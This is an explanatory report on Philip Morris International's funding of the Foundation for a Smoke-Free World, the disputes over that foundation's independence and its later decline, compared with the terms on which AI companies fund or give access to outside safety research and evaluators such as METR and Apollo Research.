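# The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and AI companies' funding of independent research

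## What was the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, and what became of it?

The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World was an American non-profit that paid for research on how to end smoking. Philip Morris International (PMI), which sells Marlboro cigarettes outside the United States, founded it in September 2017 and promised it almost $1 billion over twelve years. Its managers called it independent, but the World Health Organization (WHO) and much of the public health field refused to work with it. PMI paid less than half of the promised money before ending the arrangement in 2023. In May 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking, and it still gives grants.

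The case matters outside tobacco control because a company whose product does harm paid a separate body to study that harm. Companies in other industries, including AI, do something similar, and outsiders have to decide how far to trust the research. Much of the foundation's history is publicly documented because it posted its contract with PMI on its website and files a public tax return every year.

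### The ideas behind the dispute

A researcher or organisation has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose from what their research finds. They can still do honest work, but readers have a hard time telling whether they did.

Tobacco harm reduction means moving smokers to nicotine products thought less harmful than cigarettes, such as e-cigarettes, heated tobacco and nicotine pouches. Supporters argue that burning tobacco does most of the damage, so a smoker who gets nicotine some other way should be better off. Opponents worry that many smokers will use these products alongside cigarettes, and that people who never smoked will take them up.

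PMI has a large stake in the answer. *Heated tobacco products* (Bialous and Glantz, 2018) reports that PMI began the large-scale launch of IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it, in December 2014, and that IQOS took 10% of the Japanese tobacco market in less than a year. The paper also quotes an internal PMI plan from 2014 whose aims included making harm reduction a legitimate public policy and finding allies among scientists. PMI's conflict of interest is that it gains financially from findings in favour of harm reduction, whether or not they are right. This doesn't make the idea false. In 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed 20 products of ZYN, a nicotine pouch brand that PMI now owns, to carry the claim that switching from cigarettes lowers the risk of several diseases, as Global Action to End Smoking's *Global Action Community Newsletters* reported that July.

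Governments had already agreed on how to treat such conflicts. The Framework Convention, the WHO treaty on tobacco control, had 181 parties in 2017. Its Article 5.3 obliges them to protect health policy from the interests of the tobacco industry. The guidelines to the article add that governments should avoid partnerships with the industry and take no money from it or from anyone working to further its interests. Article 5.3 binds only governments, so universities and journals had to decide for themselves how to treat the foundation.

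### Earlier research bodies

Tobacco companies had paid for science through separate bodies before. Cigarette makers set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer was reaching the public, and later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research. When secondhand smoke became the issue, the industry launched the Center for Indoor Air Research. According to CU Anschutz's *Why the Colorado School of Public Health will refuse Big Tobacco money*, the center funded academics and others for studies whose underlying purpose was to divert attention from secondhand smoke.

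Litigation ended both research bodies. In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers settled with 46 states that had sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Summary of Key Points in the Master Settlement Agreement* lists the two bodies and the industry's Tobacco Institute among the organisations that the companies had to disband. Truth Initiative's *New report* says they were disbanded for their part in deceiving the public about the dangers of smoking. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement* explains that the companies may never revive the Council for Tobacco Research but may re-form the other two organisations under closer oversight.

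Philip Morris Incorporated, now Philip Morris USA, signed the agreement, as Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019) notes. PMI, today a separate company, was not one of the four signatories, so the duty to close the old research bodies fell on the American company. PMI started a new research body nineteen years later.

### The launch and the refusals

PMI announced the foundation on 13 September 2017 at the Global Tobacco and Nicotine Forum, a conference that the tobacco industry funds. The company pledged about $80 million a year for twelve years, or $960 million in all. Although $80 million a year was a large sum for tobacco research, it was only about 1% of PMI's yearly profit and roughly half the reported cost of its sponsorship of Ferrari's Formula One team, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, a page on a wiki run by the University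 of Bath's tobacco researchers.

The foundation's first president, Derek Yach, had headed WHO's Tobacco Free Initiative and worked at WHO while governments were negotiating the Framework Convention, which made him an unlikely partner for a cigarette company. Under him, the foundation aimed to support research on harm reduction and quitting, identify the right interventions, monitor the industry, and prepare tobacco farmers for a fall in demand. When an interviewer asked Yach in January 2018 whether PMI's money created a conflict of interest, he replied that he saw "a confluence of interest" because both sides wanted to reduce the damage smoking does.

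The treaty's own office, the Convention Secretariat, replied six days later, on 19 September. In *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control Secretariat's statement*, it called the foundation a clear attempt to breach the Framework Convention by interfering in public policy. It warned that any government that collaborated with the foundation would be breaking Article 5.3 and added, plainly referring to Yach, that the treaty "had no single architect".

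WHO (2017) followed on 28 September with fuller reasons. It argued that if PMI wanted a smoke-free world, it would support tobacco taxes, graphic warnings and advertising bans instead of fighting them. PMI had spent about $24 million on a six-year arbitration over large health warnings in Uruguay, a country of fewer than four million people, and had just lost. WHO also recalled that the industry had sold "light" and "mild" cigarettes as an alternative to quitting while knowing that they were no less harmful. It accepted that many questions about harm reduction were still open, but said that tobacco companies should not pay for the research that answers them.

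When 123 health groups urged PMI to stop making cigarettes immediately, it replied that its customers would switch to competitors' brands. That is probably true if one company acts alone, and it is a fair reason not to close the factories overnight, but it doesn't explain the lawsuit against Uruguay.

The editors of the journal *Tobacco Control* decided that peer review and disclosure of funding, which journals already used to deal with conflicts of interest, were not enough. They had refused papers with tobacco industry funding since 2013, and *Why Tobacco Control still won't publish tobacco industry funded work* (Barnoya, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) extended the rule to research and researchers funded through bodies such as the foundation. Tobacco companies had manipulated science for decades while peer review and disclosure were in place, so the editors saw no reason to expect these checks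 to work now. They also wrote that colleagues could differ on the merits of e-cigarettes and still agree on keeping the industry out. They accepted that the rule would exclude sound studies along with bad ones. BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, has since also barred authors with personal financial ties to the industry from its journals.

In January 2018 the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada announced that they would take no money from the foundation. Dyer (2018), in *North American public health schools decline funding from tobacco funded foundation*, counted 19 schools by early February. The foundation had claimed that its bylaws met standards that tobacco control experts had published for the use of industry money. The deans called this untrue in their statement, published by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2018). They wrote that nobody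 outside the foundation knew how it had chosen its research agenda, and that PMI was gaining good publicity while still marketing cigarettes.

The deans compared the foundation with the Legacy Foundation, now called Truth Initiative. Tobacco companies funded Legacy too, but they did so because the 1998 settlement forced them to, and they had no control over how it used the money. The deans therefore did not object to all tobacco money. They said they would reconsider once they knew who set the agenda, whether an impermeable firewall separated the foundation from PMI, how PMI would use the foundation for its own benefit, and whether PMI would commit to a timetable for phasing out cigarettes.

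A better design could have dealt with some of this, for instance by having someone with no link to PMI choose the research topics. But no bylaws could have set a date for the end of cigarette sales, and the Convention Secretariat treated the source of the money as decisive. Yach responded to his critics by pointing to the foundation's legal documents, which answered at best half of their questions.

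He tried again in January 2019, with an open letter asking WHO's Executive Board to consider how to work with the foundation. *Public health round-up* (2019), a news column in WHO's journal, reports that WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the board that WHO would not work with the foundation and recommended that governments refuse as well. Organizations that had already accepted the foundation's money also came under pressure. BRAC, a large charity in Bangladesh, announced in 2019 that it would return its grant, and the University of Cape Town decided to take no more after its health sciences staff objected. That October, a public health journal withdrew a special issue the foundation had been preparing, after the managing editors learned of the link to tobacco.

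### Money and leadership, 2018 to 2025

Most of what outsiders know about the foundation's finances comes from its tax returns, and its opponents have done most of the analysis. The main ones are the Bath researchers and STOP, a watchdog that publishes on the website Expose Tobacco. STOP states in Expose Tobacco's *Foundation For A Smoke-Free World Tax Return Suggests Little Has Changed* (2024) that it is funded by Bloomberg Philanthropies, the charity of the businessman Michael Bloomberg. The Bath researchers have worked with STOP, for example on an article about the foundation that Corporate Accountability's *New paper* (2021) describes. So the critics also have a funder with a cause, which is reducing tobacco use, though Bloomberg's charity has no product whose sales depend on the outcome. Anyone can check the critics' figures against the returns, but not their interpretations of the foundation's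 motives.

PMI paid the full $80 million in both 2018 and 2019. In 2020 it paid $45 million, and the two sides amended the pledge agreement, the contract that set how much PMI would pay and for what purpose. The amended amount was $35 million from 2022, according to the foundation's audited accounts, which *FSFW 2021 Tax Return* quotes. PMI paid $40 million in 2021 and $17.5 million in 2022, the least the contract allowed. Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World People* reports that the foundation also lost 14 employees, about 38% of its staff, within a week in September 2020.

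No other donor made up the difference. In 2017 a film director whose company had worked on the launch claimed that big donations would come from sources like the Gates Foundation or Bloomberg's charity, but both quickly denied it. Until June 2020 the foundation stated on its website that it expected money from other sources. It then changed the wording to say that it "may seek" such money.

Yach's departure became public in October 2021, and two interim co-presidents ran the foundation for the next two years. In autumn 2023, the foundation announced the end of the pledge agreement and, at the same time, a new president. He was Clifford Douglas, who had led tobacco control at the American Cancer Society, one of the groups that condemned the foundation in 2017. PMI had paid $17.5 million that July and then made a final payment of $122.5 million, bringing the year's total to $140 million. The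 final payment equals seven more years at $17.5 million, enough to cover the years through 2030. In all, the foundation received about $407 million from PMI, some 42% of the original pledge.

Douglas argued that he had made PMI "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away", according to Vaping Post's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Unveils New Name, Logo and Website* (2024). He had a point, because a funder that pays every year can punish an unwelcome result by paying less the next year, and PMI gave up that power when it handed over the lump sum. Colleagues were still doubtful. Michael Cummings, a frequent co-author, called the move courageous but had advised against it for the sake of Douglas's reputation.

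On 13 May 2024 the foundation became Global Action to End Smoking. It adopted a policy of neither seeking nor accepting money from makers of tobacco or non-medicinal nicotine products, although its bylaws contain no such ban. Before the change, Tess Legg of the Bath group had warned in *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's rebrand is imminent* (2023) that the foundation would remain an industry-funded lobby group. Within a month of the change, WHO's *Alert on Philip Morris-funded Foundation name change* (2024) said that the foundation was still using PMI's money, that WHO would still not partner with it, and that governments should not do so either.

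Douglas was president for about twenty months. In February 2025 the board decided to dissolve the subsidiary that ran the foundation's farming programme in Malawi. In June the foundation announced that Douglas was leaving and that it would cut other posts and give up its physical headquarters. Expose Tobacco's *Global Action to End Smoking Tax Return Suggests Business as Usual* (2025) treats these changes as a sign of instability. Heidi Goldstein, the chief legal officer, who took over as president, instead maintained in a press release from Global Action to End Smoking that the reorganisation guaranteed the foundation would last until the end of the smoking epidemic.

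### The foundation in 2026

The tax returns show that the organisation shrank each year. The grant figures below are from STOP's analysis in Expose Tobacco's *Global Action to End Smoking Tax Return Sheds Light* (2026), and the PMI payment figures are from Tobacco Tactics.

| Year | Received from PMI ($ million) | Grants paid ($ million) | Number of grants | Approved for later payment ($ million) |
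| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 60 | 29.5 |
| 2023 | 140 | 21.7 | 53 | 5.0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 19.5 | 47 | 9.5 |
| 2025 | 0 | 13.1 | 38 | 1.4 |

STOP suggests that more researchers may be refusing the money. That is possible, but an organisation with a fixed sum and no donations would have to cut its grants anyway, and the returns don't show how many researchers refused.

Some institutions have accepted money from Global Action to End Smoking, as the foundation is now called. Cornell University received about $160,000 in 2025 to train researchers from poorer countries in the economics of harm reduction, and the New York hospital group Northwell Health received about $169,000 for a programme to help smokers quit. In September 2026 the foundation announced a grant to the University of Chicago for work that aims to increase living kidney donation by helping people stop smoking.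 The larger sums go to older partners. Knowledge-Action-Change, a British organisation that promotes harm reduction, received $2.6 million in 2025, a fifth of what the foundation paid out that year. The foundation says it focuses on low- and middle-income countries, but 77% of its grant money in 2024 went to groups in rich ones.

Almost all of the foundation's funds are still money PMI gave it or returns on that money. The foundation had put $121.5 million into corporate bonds by the end of 2024. In 2025 its investments brought in about $5.7 million, and it received less than $6,000 in new donations. Its total assets fell from $129.3 million to $115.4 million that year, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking*. In November 2026 the home page of Global Action to End Smoking carried an appeal for donations and news of its latest grant, for smokers with substance use disorders.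 If the assets keep shrinking at the 2025 rate and no new donor appears, they will run out in about 2034.

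## Was the foundation independent of Philip Morris?

The foundation claimed to meet criteria that tobacco control researchers published in 2009. This is fairly easy to check, because anyone can compare the criteria with the foundation's legal documents.

### The rules on paper

The criteria grew out of a 2007 workshop in Austin, Texas. Some of its 30 participants took tobacco money for research, and others thought that nobody in tobacco control should. Cohen, Zeller and colleagues, in *Criteria for evaluating tobacco control research funding programs*, then proposed eight tests for any scheme in which tobacco companies pay for research:

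1. The process for choosing projects is open, and the reviewers do not work for the industry.
2. Researchers compete for grants on scientific merit.
3. Researchers or their institutions own the data and are free to publish.
4. Nobody with a stake in the results sets the research agenda.
5. An independent board runs the scheme without needing the sponsor's approval.
6. A written and enforceable policy guards against conflicts of interest and prohibits some relationships outright.
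7. The industry gains as little good publicity as possible.
8. The scheme has a realistic chance of coming into existence.

The foundation did well on the third test, at least in its promises. Yach (2018), in *Building a Foundation to accelerate an end to smoking*, wrote that grantees would be free to publish and that the foundation would ask them to register their studies in advance and share their raw data. The problems were with the agenda, the board and the conflicts of interest.

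In 2018 van der Eijk, Bero and Malone examined the foundation's certificate of incorporation, bylaws and pledge agreement in *Philip Morris International-funded 'Foundation for a Smoke-Free World'*. One of the three had already criticised the foundation in public, but they quote the clauses they object to, so readers can judge for themselves. Yach had said that no board member could have ties to tobacco companies, but the three found no such rule in these documents. Under the bylaws, a director with a financial interest in a tobacco company had to disclose it, and the other directors could then vote to waive the conflict without outside review. The policy covered money but not friendships or scientific collaborations, and it did not say how large a gift had to be to count.

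Many charities let their boards waive conflicts of interest, but this power matters more when all the money comes from one company with a stake in the results and the board is as closed as this one was. Yach, whom PMI had reimbursed for his time while he helped plan the foundation, chose the first directors. After that, the board elected its own members and could dismiss them. Of the six directors in July 2018, two had worked at PepsiCo, Yach's former employer. Only one seemed to have any background in tobacco, as an advocate of crop diversification in Africa. A director had to chair the committee that oversaw the science, and the board could remove the committee's members without giving a reason.

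The pledge agreement was a bigger problem than the bylaws. PMI had to keep paying only if the foundation left its stated purpose unchanged and worked exclusively towards it. Two-thirds of the directors could vote to change the purpose, but the McCabe Centre, a legal research group whose analysis Tobacco Tactics summarises, pointed out that the foundation could then lose the rest of the pledge. The foundation did pay for research on quitting medicines and phone apps, so the centre's argument that the purpose left no room for helping people quit without a substitute product is too strict. But none of the foundation's seven listed purposes mentions tobacco taxes or advertising bans, which cut cigarette sales without giving the industry anything else to sell. PMI could keep most of its money away from research on these measures without interfering in any grant.

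The agreement legally bound PMI to keep paying, which was Yach's one good answer to the worry about a displeased funder. This protection lasted three years, until the two sides lowered the payments in September 2020. They also replaced the agreement's description of the foundation as free from PMI's "influence, whether direct or indirect" with wording that ruled out only "improper influence". A further clause allowed the foundation to exchange information with PMI to advance its purpose.

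Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023), in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, take the new wording as a sign that PMI was exerting influence and wanted the right to do so. The wording doesn't show that PMI was exerting influence, since a lawyer might add such a clause simply to permit ordinary contact with a donor. But the foundation gave up the plain promise it had been quoting to its critics.

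In 2017, Joanna Cohen and Thomas Eissenberg, two of the researchers behind the 2009 criteria, rejected Yach's use of them. In August 2021, they and five colleagues wrote in BMJ's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* that the foundation still did not meet the criteria and had become less independent. Five of the seven had funding from Bloomberg Philanthropies. The paper also cited a lawsuit in which a former employee alleged that the foundation was doing the industry's bidding. The parties settled out of court in June 2021, so no judge ruled on the allegation.

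### What PMI wanted

An internal PMI document from 2014, a ten-year plan for corporate affairs, was later leaked to Reuters. According to the passages Tobacco Tactics quotes, PMI wanted people to see it as "part of the solution" to the harm of smoking. It planned to build coalitions of outside groups that could act as credible messengers, and to amplify supporters of harm reduction against people it called "prohibitionists". It also still intended to increase its share of the cigarette market.

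This is good evidence of motive. A foundation under a former WHO official fits the plan closely, and PMI probably expected some benefit of this kind when it made the pledge. But PMI wrote the plan three years before the launch, and the quoted passages do not mention a foundation. Even Tobacco Tactics says only that the foundation "may well be interpreted" as the plan put into practice. PMI's internal business case for the foundation would be much better evidence, and van der Eijk and colleagues called for its release. The plan also doesn't show whether the funded research was sound, because PMI could gain respectability from good research as well as bad.

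### The research it paid for

Legg and colleagues tried to find out what the money had produced, leaving out the farming programme. From September 2017 to September 2021, they checked the websites of the foundation and its grantees every week, set up daily news alerts and searched for papers by researchers the foundation funded. They gathered more than 700 items, including tax returns, blog posts, event programmes and journal articles.

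Legg and colleagues compared this material with the Science for Profit Model, which Legg, Gilmore and another colleague had published in 2021. The model classifies the ways in which tobacco, drug, chemical, fossil fuel, alcohol and food companies have influenced science. They looked for four of its broad strategies (skewing the evidence, undermining unwelcome evidence, spreading favourable messages and building trust in the industry) and found examples of all four. They also checked the foundation-funded papers for seven kinds of "safe" research, meaning research that helps the industry or at least does not threaten its sales, and found all seven.

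The coding of safe research is the weakest part of the study. The seven kinds of safe research include research on reducing the harm from a product instead of its use, and research that treats industry products as a solution to a health problem. A careful, publicly funded trial of e-cigarettes could fall under both. So this result mostly confirms that the foundation paid for harm reduction research, as its purpose required, and is little evidence of that research's quality. Legg and colleagues had no comparison group, though they could have coded a set of government-funded papers on e-cigarettes in the same way.

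Their evidence on disclosure is stronger because it doesn't depend on the typology. Several articles the foundation listed as its own publications had no explicit statement of its funding when published, and others named the foundation but not PMI. A review of e-cigarettes and lung health drew on studies funded by several tobacco companies, but readers could discover this only by looking up each study. For a paper on F1000, where authors suggest their own reviewers, the foundation invited one of its grantees, who praised the paper without declaring the connection. The other reviewer asked for several revisions.

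The most serious case involved the journal *Drugs and Alcohol Today*, which published nine papers on the Framework Convention between May and July 2020, all by the foundation's staff or grantees. Both the editor-in-chief and the guest editor had financial links to the foundation, which the journal did not declare. In February 2021 the publisher attached an expression of concern to all nine papers, citing "credible concerns" about the editorial process. Legg and colleagues accept that nobody knows whether the links affected the decision to publish. The special issue that another journal withdrew in 2019 was also on the Framework Convention. The foundation's public relations firm had asked that journal to let Yach choose the contributors from among the grantees.

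The foundation also paid for news coverage, awarding more than $1.3 million to two outlets, *Filter Magazine* and *Vida News*. *Filter*, which also took money from PMI and other nicotine companies, wrote that researchers had "conclusively debunked" the idea that vaping leads young people to smoke, but the paper it cited had concluded that the question was still open. Some other examples are less convincing. Legg and colleagues accuse foundation staff of misrepresenting a study when they wrote that flavours were not a main driver of youth vaping. The staff's reading is at least arguable, because the study ranked flavours third among the reasons for use.

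Legg and colleagues relied mainly on public documents, which would be unlikely to reveal covert activity. They also made no claim about intent. Their conclusion that the foundation was an industry-influenced lobby group is about its effects, and researchers can serve a funder's interests without meaning to.

### Whether a separate foundation earns more trust

Missing declarations matter if knowing who paid for the research would change how readers judge it. *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* (2024) reports an experiment that tested this. In October 2020 the researchers, some of them from the Bath group, recruited 1,580 UK adults and randomly assigned each to read about PMI, the foundation or Cancer Research UK, a large charity with no tobacco money. The descriptions came from the organisations' own websites, but the foundation's left out its funding. Participants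 then answered four questions about how much they trusted the organisation, its scientists and their results.

The researchers excluded people who had no opinion on at least one question, which left 1,337. Cancer Research UK had an average trust score of 5.79, the foundation 5.04 and PMI 4.66. The researchers then told the foundation group where the foundation's money came from and asked the questions again. The group now had less trust in the scientists' good intentions, their results and the foundation's use of those results. Its trust in the scientists' competence did not change significantly. Each fall was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation when calculated from the reported statistics.

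The experiment shows that people trust a body like the foundation somewhat more when they don't know who pays for it. Readers of the papers without funding declarations were in that position. The researchers also conclude that passing money through a third party makes the science seem more trustworthy, but the experiment doesn't establish this. PMI and the foundation differed in more than the route the money took, since PMI sells cigarettes and the foundation described itself as working to end smoking. Also, no group learned about the funding at the start.

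### The grantees' experience

None of this proves that PMI or the foundation told researchers what to find, and the little direct evidence suggests that they did not. Etter, a researcher at the University of Geneva, interviewed grantees, board members, Yach and outside experts for *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World after two years* (2020). He had no outside funding for the work and declared no competing interests. Two grantees told him that the foundation had not interfered in their work or tried to influence their results. Board members said that PMI played no part in choosing grants. All these people had reasons to say so, and two grantees are very few, but critics have not produced a grantee who says that the foundation interfered.

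Etter still thought the foundation's independence was weak. PMI was its only source of income, and Yach had earned $795,000 in 2018. The foundation had stopped publishing its board minutes after May 2019 and for a time kept the names of its scientific advisers secret.

A funder can also shape research without interfering, by choosing which questions and which people to pay for. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes. Among studies without financial conflicts of interest, 95.1% found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those funded by the tobacco industry. The gap could come from biased methods, easier questions or the choice of sympathetic researchers, and the two percentages aren't enough to determine which. They also cover industry funding in general, not the foundation's grants in particular.

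Etter described how such selection could work at the foundation and partly blamed its opponents. Grantees reported that colleagues had shunned or bullied them. The worst case was probably Marewa Glover's. She had a large grant to reduce smoking among indigenous people in New Zealand. Other academics tried to stop local health authorities from working with her, and she took legal action over remarks she considered defamatory. Etter argued that this treatment kept experienced researchers away and made the foundation more secretive, since it withheld grantees' names to protect them. If he is right, the boycott helped cause some of the faults that the boycott's supporters complained about. The foundation could still have published far more about how it chose its grants without exposing anyone.

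### The case for the foundation

Yach mainly argued that PMI and public health had a confluence of interest. He argued that if PMI could make money by moving smokers to safer products, research that sped up the move would be good for both. He wrote that he had at first shared his critics' distrust. He changed his mind over several months, after looking at evidence on less harmful products, the closure of cigarette factories and falling demand for tobacco leaf.

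This is true of smokers who would otherwise have kept smoking and who switch completely to a PMI product. But PMI loses a customer when a smoker quits nicotine, and it gains one when a young person who never smoked starts using its pouches. A fair study of harm reduction has to count all of these people, and PMI's interest matches the public's only for the first group.

He also argued that people should judge research on its merits, not by who paid for it. This is reasonable for a single study, because a sceptical reader can check the work if the researchers registered their plan in advance and shared their data. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World (2020) made the same case in its reply to Etter, and named Jed Rose, a co-inventor of the nicotine patch, among its grantees. But checking studies one at a time can't reveal the studies that nobody funded, which is why Cohen and colleagues made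 the research agenda a separate test. And readers can allow for a funder's interests only if the paper discloses them.

The shortage of other money is a better argument. Cohen and colleagues had themselves complained that tobacco caused almost 30% of cancer deaths in the United States while tobacco research received 2.3% of the National Cancer Institute's budget in 2003. Yach told Etter that he had looked for money elsewhere and could not raise enough. Etter found few other funders of harm reduction research on this scale, particularly in poorer countries. Some useful studies probably never took place because researchers refused the foundation's money.

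The evidence for harm reduction has also held up fairly well, and opponents who treated it as only an industry invention were wrong. Etter considered it almost certain that replacing cigarettes with products that do not burn tobacco would reduce harm across the population. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical trials, has concluded with high certainty that nicotine e-cigarettes help more smokers quit than nicotine patches or gum do. In 2026 the US regulator allowed ZYN pouches to carry a reduced-risk claim, which also supports harm reduction for smokers who switch. These findings do not show how many young people will take up the products or what effects decades of use will have.

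Whether the products reduce harm and whether their maker should pay for the science are separate questions. Legg and colleagues accept that some of the products may help, but they want the producers to have no role in tobacco control science. Eissenberg had argued that tobacco companies should pay for tests of their products, because otherwise the public subsidises the companies. The two views are closer than they look, since a company can pay for research without choosing its topic.

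Cohen and colleagues compared four ways to fund research with tobacco companies' money. A dedicated tobacco tax, which California has used for many years, and court-ordered payments gave companies the least control and did the least to improve their image, but both are hard to bring about. Direct grants from companies to universities were the easiest to arrange and the least acceptable. Voluntary payments through a third party, the foundation's model, fell in between, provided that the third party did not depend solely on the tobacco industry for its existence, a condition the foundation never met.

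Cohen and colleagues' example of a third party that worked was the Health Effects Institute, which car makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency jointly fund, usually under five-year agreements. Sponsors can comment on the institute's draft research plans, but its own research committee makes the final decisions. One of the paper's authors worked there, so the praise is not entirely disinterested. Still, PMI's foundation had no comparable public funder. As of 2009, Cohen and colleagues knew of no case in which tobacco companies had given research money to a truly independent third party.

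## On what terms do AI companies pay for outside safety and policy research?

PMI gave its money to one organisation under one contract. AI companies support outside work on safety and policy in several ways, and some of the most important work involves no payment. A tobacco researcher can buy cigarettes in a shop, but nobody outside OpenAI can study an unreleased OpenAI model, or the records of how people use ChatGPT, unless OpenAI agrees. An outside evaluator, meaning a separate organisation that tests or investigates a company's models, may therefore need access more than money.

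For each arrangement, it helps to know who pays, who chooses the topics and grantees, who controls publication, who controls access to models and data, and who can end the support.

### Grants through shared funds

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum. Its AI Safety Fund dates from October 2023 and has received a little over $10 million in total, roughly an eighth of what PMI paid its foundation in 2018 alone. According to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the money came from the four companies and from philanthropic donors such as Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

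The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund at first. The fund asked for proposals in late 2024 and received more than 100. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, lists 11 new grantees, who had received more than $5 million between them. The Forum called the review rigorous but did not name the reviewers in the announcement. It plans to spend the rest of the money on narrow projects aimed at "urgent bottlenecks", so the companies' own association now decides what counts as urgent, which would be a step backwards under the 2009 criteria for tobacco money.

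The Alignment Project gives its donors less influence over which research gets funded. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, created the fund for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI gave it $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the grant pays for more of the projects that experts had already vetted and doesn't influence the selection. This is OpenAI's own account, but it is believable because the proposals were reviewed before the money arrived. OpenAI can still decide not to give again, which would hurt the fund but probably not close it, whereas PMI's foundation never found a second donor.

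Projects usually get between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing power. Their subjects range from game theory to cryptography. OpenAI concedes that outsiders often struggle to do work that depends on the most advanced models, and a grant alone doesn't change this.

### Small grants and missing data

In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for studies of AI and mental health, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000. Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, argued that a company that offers a pittance for research while holding back what researchers need is buying the appearance of concern. They pointed out that the median research grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918, more than six times OpenAI's largest. They also noted that a week before the offer, OpenAI's lawyers had argued that the company was not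 to blame for the suicide of a California teenager who had used ChatGPT.

Matias and Epps go too far when they write that underfunded studies "inevitably" produce inconclusive results. A researcher could probably test how a chatbot answers several thousand messages about self-harm for well under $100,000. Following patients for years costs more, and they mostly have such studies in mind.

Their complaint about data is stronger. OpenAI's researchers have reportedly found ways to identify users who may be in distress. Outsiders would learn most from those users' records, but even a full-sized federal grant wouldn't give them access. Matias and Epps want OpenAI to set up a data access programme that protects users' privacy, and AI companies to commit 3–5% of their annual research budgets to independent safety science. They took the percentage from the Human Genome Project, which set aside that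 share for work on the ethical, legal and social questions it raised.

Taking the money may also make the research harder. In their own projects, Matias and Epps found that grieving families who blame technology companies refuse to talk to scientists those companies pay. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported the grantwashing charge and said some observers had welcomed the grants. OpenAI did not respond to the Chronicle's questions.

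### A testing institute with company funders

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit best known for rating films and apps for parents, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026. The institute tests AI products that children use and publishes ratings, an approach modelled on car crash tests. *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) put its budget at $20 million a year. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation and several wealthy individuals (Common Sense Media, 2026). The institute's list of funders gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much of the budget comes from companies.

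Common Sense Media discloses the conflict of interest, stating on the institute's website that some funders make products the institute tests. It also says the institute has sole responsibility for its standards and "complete editorial independence" over what it publishes. Current employees and affiliates of funders cannot sit on the institute's board of advisers, but former ones can. One adviser is a former head of AI at Apple and Google, though neither company is listed as a funder.

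The best evidence for the institute's independence is the record of its parent, Common Sense Media, which had rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk". It also rated Google's Gemini product for schools "high risk", although Google does not appear among the institute's funders. Bruce Reed, who leads the institute, told Hendrix that companies whose products it rates "yell" at it all the time and have no say in the results. But these ratings came before the institute opened. It would be much better evidence if a funder's next product received a harsher rating and that funder then paid again.

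The institute at least needs no one's permission to test products that are already on sale. This protects it from a pressure that evaluators of unreleased models can't avoid, since they need the developer to give them access.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR, a non-profit, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. It states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use "significant free tokens" from these companies, which give it free use of their models for research and engineering as well as for its tests. METR does not give the value of the tokens alongside that statement. In an August 2026 funding update, it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR could probably pay for much of its use of public models if it had to, but it could not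 buy access to unreleased ones.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, by contrast generally asks whoever it works for to pay the market rate, because it believes evaluators should earn a fair income, as they do in established industries. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the outcome and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. These rules cover the current contract but don't address how the hope of future contracts might influence an evaluation.

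Apollo also refuses "miscellaneous grants" from organisations whose models it evaluates. Two weeks after Apollo published this rule, the Frontier Model Forum named it as a grantee of the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI partly funds. The rule may not cover pooled funds, but the case shows how few sources of money this field has.

Anthropic went furthest in giving evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like" access and argued that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

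When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it.

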